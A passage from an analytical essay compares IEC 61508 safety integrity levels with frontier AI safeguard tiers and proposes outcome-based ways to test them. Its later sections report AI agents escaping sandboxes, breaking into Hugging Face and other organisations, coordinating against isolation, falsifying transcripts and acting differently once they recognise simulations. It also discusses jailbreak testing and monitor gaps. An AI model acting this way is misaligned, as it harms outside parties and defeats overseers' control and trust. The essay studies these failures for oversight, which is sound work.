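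The closest thing to a test of levels against outcomes comes from computer security. *sec-certs* (2023) matched 5,356 Common Criteria certificates with a public database of vulnerabilities and found at least one vulnerability for 362 of them. Products at higher assurance levels did not tend to have fewer vulnerabilities (correlation −0.02), but their vulnerabilities tended to be less severe on average (correlation −0.28).

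These correlations don't adjust for how many people use a product or how hard researchers attack it. The comparison also leaves out smartcards, because their makers seldom report vulnerabilities to the public database. This omission is serious because the ROCA vulnerability affected 16 certified smartcards, and *SoK* (2026) lists ROCA among the critical vulnerabilities in products certified at high levels. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) points out that products at different levels may also have different security features.

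### Confounding by criticality

Comparing SIL 2 and SIL 3 functions in service would have a similar problem. More dangerous functions are assigned higher levels, but the danger also tends to lead engineers to make them simpler and more redundant, and operators to watch them more closely. Any of these could cause a difference in failure rates.

Suppose that the extra SIL 3 techniques achieve nothing at all. The SIL 3 functions have a quarter as much code and a quarter as many faults, and their backup channels make half of the failures harmless. They then have an eighth of the dangerous failures:

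1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8

Confounding can exaggerate the benefit of a level or hide it. A researcher could easily credit the techniques with this eightfold improvement. If operators notice 80% of the dangerous failures at SIL 3 and only 20% at SIL 2, however, the recorded rates show only a twofold difference.

Real records have the same ambiguity. Zhao and colleagues note that Airbus flight control systems have apparently had no critical failure in a vast amount of flying. The software may almost never fail, or the diverse channels may have masked its failures. Graydon and Holloway add that careful developers may explain both conformity to a standard and safe operation.

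### A comparison of SIL 2 and SIL 3

In a better study, researchers would define the outcome before looking at the data. To test a claim about failure rates, they would count only dangerous failures that investigators trace to software, not all faults. They would also need the exposure for each design and software version, in operating hours or demands, and should exclude periods in which nobody would have noticed a failure.

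Next, researchers would match SIL 2 designs with SIL 3 designs of similar size, complexity and redundancy, preferably from the same supplier. They could also compare functions just on either side of the boundary between the levels. A low-demand function that needs a risk reduction factor of 900 is SIL 2, and one that needs 1,100 is SIL 3. The two are almost equally critical, but their developers follow different columns of the technique tables. The comparison would be unfair if analysts adjusted their calculations to avoid the cost of SIL 3, so researchers should check whether unusually many functions have a required factor just below 1,000.

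Matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded. Daniels's proposed experiment would avoid such differences by using the same software at every level, but it would count faults rather than failures in service.

The people who decide whether software caused a failure, and whether the failure was dangerous, should not know the software's level, so someone else would first remove the certificate, the supplier's name and other clues from the reports. Two people would classify each report independently and then resolve any disagreements, as two of the *sec-certs* researchers did when they checked a sample of their matches. The researchers would publish their analysis plan in advance and publish the result whatever it was. The same design would suit other graded schemes, including safeguard tiers for AI.

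### How many failures the comparison needs

Suppose that both groups run for the same number of hours and have eight dangerous failures between them. If the levels have equal failure rates, each failure is equally likely to come from either group. The probability that at least seven of the eight come from SIL 2 is then

(8 + 1) / 2⁸ = 3.5%

Researchers using a one-sided 5% test would therefore conclude that SIL 3 is better if they saw seven or eight failures at SIL 2. If SIL 2 really fails ten times as often, each failure has a 10/11 chance of coming from SIL 2, and the probability of that result is

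(10/11)⁸ + 8 × (10/11)⁷ × (1/11) = 84%

The power of the test is its chance of detecting a tenfold difference in failure rates between levels if one exists. The hours below are calculated for systems that fail at the upper limit of their level's band.

| Levels compared | Failure rates, per hour | Hours per level for eight failures in total | Time with 1,000 units per level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
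| SIL 2 and SIL 3 | 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ | 7.3 million | 10 months |
| SIL 3 and SIL 4 | 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ | 73 million | 8.3 years |

The 84% power applies if the study continues until the eighth failure. If it stops after 7.3 million hours, there may be fewer than eight failures, and the power falls to about 66%. A fixed-length study of SIL 2 and SIL 3 needs about 10 million hours per level to reach 84%.

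A positive result would show that SIL 3 is better than SIL 2, but not that it is ten times better. If seven failures come from SIL 2 and one from SIL 3, the 90% confidence interval for the true ratio is 1.1 to 155. To have a good chance of ruling out a factor of two or less, the researchers would need about 21 failures, or 19 million hours per level. If the real factor is only two, as the maturity studies might suggest, detecting any difference would take about 60 failures.

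The calculation also treats the failures as independent, but failures in copies of the same program aren't. One bad SIL 2 design could cause all seven failures, and researchers would then learn about that design, not about SIL 2. They should therefore count each fault once and include many designs. Bishop's worst-case bound permits an average of 0.027 dangerous faults per program at SIL 2 and 0.0027 at SIL 3. Even if every fault eventually caused a failure, researchers would need about 270 designs at each level to expect to see eight dangerous faults in total. Comparing SIL 1 with SIL 2 would take only about 27 designs at each level, so it makes sense to start there.

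### Getting the records

Few suppliers will have enough comparable designs, so researchers would have to combine records from several. Manufacturers have the fault logs and sales figures, operators know the running hours and what failed, and certifiers have the assessment reports. According to Graydon and Holloway, firms may fear that competitors will copy their success or that someone will use the data in a legal claim. Fusani and Lami could describe their own examples only vaguely because the assessors had signed non-disclosure agreements. Daniels doubts that industry will release service histories for DO-178B software, or even that such histories exist.

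Experiments with people are no easier to arrange. *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (Holloway and Johnson, 2014) proposed testing whether regulators can judge safety arguments, but called the chance of recruiting enough regulators "miniscule".

Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted broker combine and anonymise firms' data before passing them to researchers. For the comparison of SIL 2 and SIL 3, the broker would need each design's level, size, redundancy and operating hours, and a description of every failure. The broker could remove the clues to the level along with the names. In an industry with only three or four suppliers, competitors might still recognise a product from its size and operating hours, so the broker may have to group such details into broad ranges.

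Suppliers should commit their records before anyone calculates a result. Otherwise, a firm whose SIL 3 products had done no better than its SIL 2 products could withdraw, and the published difference would be too large.

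## What AI safeguard tiers claim

Researchers who wanted to compare AI safeguards in the same way would first need to know what outcome each level promises. A safeguard tier is a grade of required AI protections that a model's capability or intended use triggers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies of this kind. (METR is a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models.)

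Anthropic's scheme started out much like IEC 61508. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined levels of capability and the measures that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each. Anthropic called these groups of measures AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and committed to pause development if it couldn't put them in place in time. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". Like a SIL, an ASL combined a grade, a list of measures and an assumed reduction in risk, but Anthropic gave no figure for acceptable risk.

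### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and has four thresholds:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons:** A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that might cause a catastrophe.
- **Novel chemical and biological weapons:** A model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
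- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings:** AI systems have enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research and development (R&D):** Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

The company no longer lists the controls that future models will need, because it found such lists "overly rigid". Instead, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. For known weapons, they should argue that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing the model.

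Anthropic separates these recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans, and doesn't commit to following them unilaterally. For known weapons, it plans to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, which include filters on what users ask and what the model answers, access controls, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). It expects to meet the industry standard here but "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". For novel weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. The industry recommendation would probably require more, including security close to the fourth level on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

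One threshold, Anthropic's for automated R&D, does include numbers. It is met if models could replace the company's researchers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, a year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

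Even this threshold required judgement. Anthropic estimated in August 2026 that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The next day, it announced in a stock market filing that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

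The factor of two measures the speed of research, so Anthropic could know it precisely without knowing how much risk of catastrophe its safeguards leave.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. It requires the risks associated with a High-capability model to be "sufficiently minimized" before OpenAI deploys it. For a model with Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to use.

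OpenAI announced the current version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promising stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High standard "super vague", because sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right requirement at any level of capability. The criticism is fair, since engineers want to reduce risk sufficiently at SIL 1 and at SIL 4, and they need IEC's table to know how much reduction each requires.

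In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that its model Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, which OpenAI confirmed in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was also preparing a new version of the framework.

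Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without additional mitigations, and plans mitigations for models that reach them. Google DeepMind (2025) refers to "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" when describing its risk assessments. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new Tracked Capability Levels and a stricter security standard, but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

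### The EU's rules and AI inside safety functions

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Under the Act's voluntary code of practice, developers define their own risk tiers, mainly by capability, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable after allowing a safety margin. Neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum probability of harm.

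The most direct extension of IEC 61508 to AI is a technical report, TR 5469, published by two international standards bodies. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers three uses of AI, which could all occur around the manufacturer's press:

- An AI system performs the safety function, for example by recognising a hand in a camera image and stopping the press.
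- A conventional safety function protects people from equipment that AI controls, such as an interlock on a robot arm that feeds the press.
- Engineers use AI to develop a conventional safety function, for example to write the interlock's code.

The second use changes an assessor's work the least, because the interlock can stop the arm whatever the AI does. In the first use, if the function required SIL 3, the camera system would still need a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, but its developers couldn't find a mistake by checking for an "or" typed in place of an "and". Nemko Digital, a certification firm, points out that TR 5469 offers guidance, not mandatory requirements. TR 5469's planned successor, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements for the same three uses, according to ISO/IEC's scope for a 2024 working draft.

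The table compares the schemes with IEC 61508.

| Scheme | Trigger | Measures | Remaining risk | Numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEC 61508 | Risk reduction that a function must provide | Technique tables, hardware calculations, independent assessment | Within the band for the SIL | A tenfold lower failure rate at each level |
| Anthropic | Four capability or usage thresholds | ASL-3 protections; for automated R&D, also logging and monitoring of critical development work | A "strong argument" against significantly more catastrophic harm | In the R&D trigger, none for remaining risk |
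| OpenAI | High or Critical capability | Safeguards before deployment; at Critical, also during development | "Sufficiently minimized" | None for remaining risk |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | Security and deployment mitigations | Acceptable in the company's judgement | None for remaining risk |
| EU AI Act and code | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Acceptable by the developer's own criteria | In the trigger, none for remaining risk |
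| TR 5469 | Use of AI in or around a safety function | Guidance on methods and processes | Depends on the safety function | No binding figure |

### How far the comparison with SILs goes

The AI schemes share IEC 61508's main weakness, which is that nobody has shown how much risk the measures at each level remove. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A clean result would mainly show that Anthropic had followed its procedures, much like the manufacturer's SIL 3 certificate.

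Anthropic's move from lists of controls to arguments resembles the proposal by Habli, Hawkins and Kelly to argue from specific dangerous failures. Both approaches still need someone to judge whether the argument is strong enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The policy requires external review only when a model is past the automated R&D threshold and the company has removed important information from the public report. A trust that oversees the company can also request a review. By contrast, IEC 61508 recommends that an outside organisation carry out every SIL 4 assessment.

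The triggers also work differently, because AI developers usually choose a tier by what the model can do, not by how much the risk must fall. Suppose two models have the same dangerous capability, but one is available to 10,000 vetted researchers and the other to 100 million people. If one person in ten million is a serious attacker, the public model has about ten among its users and the restricted one almost certainly has none. The public model needs much stronger safeguards to reach the same risk, but both models cross the same threshold. Anthropic relaxes its filters for trusted users, but it doesn't calculate how much protection each group requires.

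Attackers make it hard even to define a failure rate. Imagine a filter that stops 99.9% of harmful requests. Its failure probability of 10⁻³ per request equals the SIL 3 limit for functions that act on demand. But an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a good chance of getting at least one past it:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

Real attackers can improve their odds by learning from each refusal, and others can copy a jailbreak that works. The developer could report failures per request, per attacker or per month, and the same filter would look excellent per request and poor per attacker. IEC 61508 can use hours and demands because a machine such as a press doesn't adapt to get around its interlock. AI developers share no comparable unit of exposure.

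They also change their systems too quickly to build up a long service record. Anthropic planned from the start to update its ASL-3 filters regularly, so the zero-failure formula would not apply. The rules change quickly too, with Anthropic issuing nine versions of its policy in less than three years, while IEC has published two editions of its software requirements since 1998.

Finally, some AI commitments depend on competitors. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument for safety, but only while it has a significant lead or if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument. It says it may also pause in other circumstances. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stop, the least careful ones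 set the pace. That may be true, but these conditions mean that a tier doesn't guarantee a fixed level of protection, whereas the press manufacturer couldn't use a competitor's worse interlock as a reason to lower its SIL target.

### Should there be a number for acceptable risk?

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose numerical limits on risk, such as a limit on how much a model may increase the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They recommend using these limits to help set capability thresholds, but basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds for now, because risk estimates are still unreliable.

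One advantage of numbers is that people can add them up, which they can't do with risks that developers describe only as "low". Suppose regulators allowed each of 20 developers a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. The total would be about one in 500 a year, and the public could debate whether to accept it.

Putting numbers on risks can also expose assumptions. Anthropic says its Risk Reports "quantify risk", but the headings in its *Risk Report* (2026) grade risk in words. One heading claims that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support it, two using "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify the stronger wording if they were largely independent, but not if they shared a weakness. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more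 often than Anthropic believes. Putting a probability on each claim would force the analysts to decide how much the evidence overlaps.

The argument against numerical limits is that nobody could check them against experience. By the zero-failure formula, confirming a limit of one in 10,000 a year at 95% confidence would take 30,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 1,500 years for 20 developers. The estimates would therefore depend on expert judgement, and a developer eager to release a model could choose assumptions that put its estimate just under the limit. Readers might mistake that estimate for a measurement, as the controller's buyer did with 10⁻⁷.

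Anthropic has already struggled with easier numbers. Its first policy required a sixfold safety buffer in its evaluations. It dropped that requirement in 2024 because the science of evaluations was too immature to support a precise figure. It revised its definition of doubled progress in April and July 2026, and acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One of its measurable goals was to find jailbreaks internally at least as well as the participants in its reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks that goal as completed in October 2026, but comparing the two groups doesn't show how many jailbreaks both missed.

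These objections are much stronger against claiming that a model meets a limit than against setting one. A published limit would let outsiders compare developers' estimates and challenge the assumptions behind them, as long as everyone treated it as a target.

Current proposals for legislation mostly attach numbers to things other than failure rates. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out five principles for regulating advanced AI. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that under these principles, authorities could block the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards don't match its capability. Amodei also proposes that developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait. A regulator could easily check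 whether a developer waited 60 days, but nobody has measured how much risk the wait would remove.

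## Checking AI safeguard tiers against outcomes

A developer can test a safeguard tier without waiting for a catastrophe by counting smaller failures, such as a filter letting a harmful answer through or an agent (an AI system that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) leaving its test environment. To compare tiers, the developer also needs to record each tier's exposure, in attempts, users or hours.

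| What to count | Exposure | What the count misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguard failures in independent tests | Attempts | Attackers with more skill or patience than the testers |
| Expert time until the first failure | Hours of work, for a stated level of skill and access | Methods that spread once someone has found them |
| Failures that people report for a reward | Participants and the hours they spent | People who keep or sell what they find |
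| Confirmed misuse | Millions of users | Misuse that nobody detects |
| Unauthorised actions by agents | Thousands of agent-hours | Actions that the monitors overlook |

### What safeguard testers have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has its own experts attack developers' safeguards. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the experts found a universal jailbreak (one that works for many kinds of harmful request) in every system they tested. The failure rate per system was therefore 100%, so it can't distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones.

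The time the experts needed is more informative. In two tests of protection against biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes for one system and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later. AISI links such progress to the extra layers of protection that several companies added.

But each figure comes from a single search. If finding a jailbreak were pure luck, with the same chance in every minute of work, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio of the two times would run from about 1 to 1,600. Experts don't rely on luck alone, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller. Having several teams attack each system separately would show how much smaller.

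AISI also found large differences by developer, type of request and type of access. The same model could resist requests about biology for hours but give way much sooner on other subjects. In data from a public competition, a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Developers assign tiers mainly by capability, so a model in a higher tier is harder to misuse only if its developer has put extra work into its safeguards.

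Reward programmes can recruit far more attackers than an institute employs, but the number of rewards paid is hard to interpret without knowing how many people tried and for how long. Two jailbreaks from 20 people in a week suggest a weaker safeguard than two from 2,000 people in a year. If nobody reports a jailbreak, the safeguard may be strong or the reward may be too small.

Confirmed misuse per million users is the measure closest to the harm people care about, but it depends on how much misuse the developer detects. If a developer improves its monitoring and catches 40% of misuse instead of 20%, while actual misuse falls by a third, the published rate rises by a third.

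The exposure can also be wrong. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on those contractor chats until April 2026. Dividing confirmed misuse by all of Anthropic's chats would therefore have included 133 million conversations the filters had not checked. Running the filters over the stored chats would show how many answers they would have blocked, although contractors may ask for different things than the public.

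### Counting what agents do without permission

AISI has also tested agents on the live internet. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reports that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions during security evaluations. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) puts the count at 10 of 122 runs, or 8% (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 15%).

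Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI tested Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards. The 8% is therefore closer to a baseline than to a measure of how well a safeguard tier works. To measure what the safeguards add, AISI would have to repeat the runs with them on.

An incident rate depends heavily on the choice of exposure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), for example, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic later found a seventh run and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, which gives a rate of one in 69 million. This rate is about 3,000 times lower because the wider search included training runs and tests unrelated to hacking, where such a break-in was much less likely.

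Hours would be a better measure than runs. Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and an agent that finishes in five minutes has far fewer opportunities to do damage.

Developers also describe misbehaviour in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and risks. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 21 of them come from Anthropic's system cards. Thirteen concern Mythos Preview and one concerns Opus 4.6. Without knowing how many hours each model worked, a reader can't tell whether Mythos Preview misbehaved at a higher rate, worked longer or had testers who recorded more incidents.

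### What 3,000 clean attempts would support

Suppose a developer promises that at most one in 1,000 attempted attacks will succeed at a given tier. This is the same limit as for a SIL 3 function that acts on demand, so testers again need about 3,000 independent attempts without a success for 95% confidence.

But attackers learn from each refusal and try variations on the same idea, so their attempts are not independent. Suppose that 30 testers make 100 attempts each and all of them fail. If success depends mainly on whether a tester has the right idea, the test contains 30 observations, not 3,000. It then supports only this limit on the share of similar testers who would succeed:

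1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

The same record supports a failure rate of 0.1% per attempt or about 10% per tester. The rate per tester is much more useful to someone who expects a few determined attackers. If a 31st tester finds a method that others can copy, the success rate per attempt may jump from almost zero to almost 100%.

Testers can instead report how many of them succeeded within a fixed time. Suppose none of 60 experienced testers found a universal jailbreak, with 40 hours each and a description of the filters. If they worked separately, this is evidence that fewer than 5% of similar people would succeed in the same time. If some testers do succeed, the report should give the time each one took. It should also include how long the developer took to fix each weakness and how long the repaired system withstood a new group of testers.

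### The incidents of 2026 as outcome data

The best-documented failure happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. Its agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated with one another although OpenAI meant to isolate them, and about 700 joined the attack.

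Anthropic's break-ins also happened during hacking tests. The company had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake at an evaluation partner had left the connection open. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress pointed out in a letter to the company that the earliest known incident had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic's fourth incident, from January, came to light about seven months later, in August.

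| Incident | Controls declared | What failed | What changed | Published exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Sandbox without direct internet access, production safeguards off | Isolation, and the response to earlier alerts | Stricter network limits, monitoring of agents' reasoning, round-the-clock alerts | "Tens of thousands" of agents, according to METR |
| Claude models in outside systems | Simulation without internet access, cyber safeguards off | Configuration, and review of only a sample of transcripts | Real-time blocking, rules for partners, wider monitoring | 141,006 runs, later 481 million transcripts |
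| Anthropic's contractor chats | Filters against biological weapons | The filters did not run | The gap ended in April 2026 | 133 million chats |

Only the contractor chats involve a tier's own protections, and the filters there were missing rather than defeated. In both hacking cases, the developers had switched safeguards off to test what the models could do. The break-ins are evidence about the containment around the tests and about when a tier applies. OpenAI requires safeguards during development only at its Critical level, which it first linked to one of its models a month after the intrusion.

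Both companies then checked whether their usual protections would have helped. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than 100-fold with the instructions and software that surround its models in production. This is the most relevant published figure for assessing a tier, because it compares agents on the same tasks with and without a set of protections. A 100-fold drop would equal two SIL steps. But "could" describes a favourable case, and confirming such a drop takes many runs. If the unprotected rate were 30%, testers would need about 1,000 runs without a compromise to support a protected rate below 0.3%.

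Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three of its main incidents. Even if these incidents were a random sample, blocking all three would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 37%. Another new monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most.

One of OpenAI's changes can be checked against a later alleged incident. In its August report, OpenAI said it expected staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. California's attorney general sued the company in November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes an allegation that an agent left its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI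 allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours. No court has tested the claim. If it is true, the run continued after detection for about four times the 30-minute limit.

The complaint also says that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of lost control but had made only 27 public. It mentions Australian government websites among the targets. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that AI companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. METR's catalogue has 44. These totals can all be correct, because each depends on what counts as an incident and who looked for it.

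### A procedure for calibrating tiers

To turn such counts into a test of a tier, developers would have to fix the rules before they see the results:

1. For each tier, publish a predicted rate for a defined outcome, and the result that would lead to a revision.
2. Log the exposure by model version, type of task and safeguards actually running.
3. Have people outside the company classify the incidents.
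4. Compare the observed rate with the prediction, and publish both.
5. Revise the tier's protections or its claim if the prediction fails.

Suppose a developer predicts at most one unauthorised action per 10,000 agent-hours at its higher tier, then logs 50,000 hours. It should expect no more than five incidents. If the prediction is right, the chance of ten or more is at most 3%, so the developer could commit in advance to revising the tier at ten. Eight incidents would be a reason to keep watching, since eight or more would occur up to 13% of the time. If there were no incidents, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.6 per 10,000 hours.

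These calculations assume that incidents are independent, and the Hugging Face attack shows how badly that assumption can fail. The attack was about 700 unauthorised actions if counted by agent, but only one if counted by cause. The developer has to choose a counting method in advance. For predicting how often containment fails, it is better to count the attack as one incident and use the number of agents as a measure of severity.

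The type of task matters just as much. In the evaluation that led to the attack, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their improvised message board. If agents had still discussed the same other tasks, removing these 198 would have cut the share of tasks discussed to about one-eleventh of what it was, with no change to any safeguard. A tier's record therefore needs an operational profile, as a controller's does.

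Comparing different models at different tiers would reintroduce confounding by criticality, because the higher tier has the more capable models. Running one model on the same tasks under each tier's protections avoids this.

Independent classification matters because first impressions can be wrong. In July, Anthropic described incidents involving its own models as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, which are failures in how the models themselves behave. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence selectively and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed.

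Outside labels also have weaknesses. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) is an AI-generated classification based on press coverage, so it can't draw on more information than the company disclosed. METR uses an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, to grade severity within its categories, and nearly half of the cases come from Anthropic's own documents. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. Blind review of a sample, as in the proposed comparison of SIL 2 and SIL 3, would be even better.

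### Rare disasters and near misses

Counting smaller failures can expose a bad tier even though the events that matter most are too rare to count. If a developer predicts at most five escapes and sees twelve, outsiders have little reason to trust its estimate of something rarer and worse. A good record on small failures is much weaker evidence that a tier is sound, because large failures may have different causes.

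Near misses could fill part of the gap if they predict disasters. Several preceded the Hugging Face intrusion. By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team saw some of this. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's responders to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the attack began within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

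A search for warnings after a disaster will probably find some. To learn what an escape predicts, researchers also need to know how many similar escapes were not followed by a disaster. Short could estimate how often a passed red signal leads to an accident because Britain's railways had counted both. Nobody has published a comparable ratio for AI agents, and it could change with every new model. None of the agents in METR's catalogue took effective steps to erase evidence from their logs, but METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the July transcripts.

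Tests before release can also miss the problem. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave it no warning of misbehaviour this serious. In a simulation Anthropic later built of the worst incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may not apply to real systems. In separate research on correcting such behaviour, Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too recent for any benchmark to measure.

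Multiplying a count of near misses by some ratio would therefore be a mistaken way to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Near misses are more useful as reasons to stop. To keep its tests paused after 5 July, OpenAI didn't need to know how often an administrator-level compromise leads to an attack on another company.

### Whether embedded evaluators could supply the data

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. These evaluators could see information that outsiders lack, including the total number of runs, which safeguards were actually switched on, and unannounced incidents.

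For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside the companies. METR's catalogue of incidents includes two that participants shared anonymously, so access has already brought out cases that the public had not seen.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was deeper but much narrower. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine. They received about 1,300 long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it withheld some quantitative detail to protect its intellectual property. METR admits it was conscious that it might discourage companies from inviting investigators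 again, but it stands by its conclusions.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks with an option to extend, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and allows employees to share confidential information. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has begun a pilot that will give METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. But Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

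Those terms could produce good accounts of individual failures but probably not failure rates, because a company that chooses the models and periods also chooses the exposure, and it may treat the number of runs as a trade secret. For calibration, the evaluators would need to draw their own random sample from a complete log and publish total agent-hours for each tier, rounded if necessary. The company could still remove technical details that would help attackers.

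Evaluators inside a company could also estimate how many incidents its monitors miss. They might plant 50 realistic but harmless incidents among the transcripts. If the monitors found 40 of those, or 80%, and eight real ones, the best estimate would be ten real incidents in total, assuming real ones are as easy to find as planted ones. Anthropic's first scan missed one of the four incidents the company now knows about.
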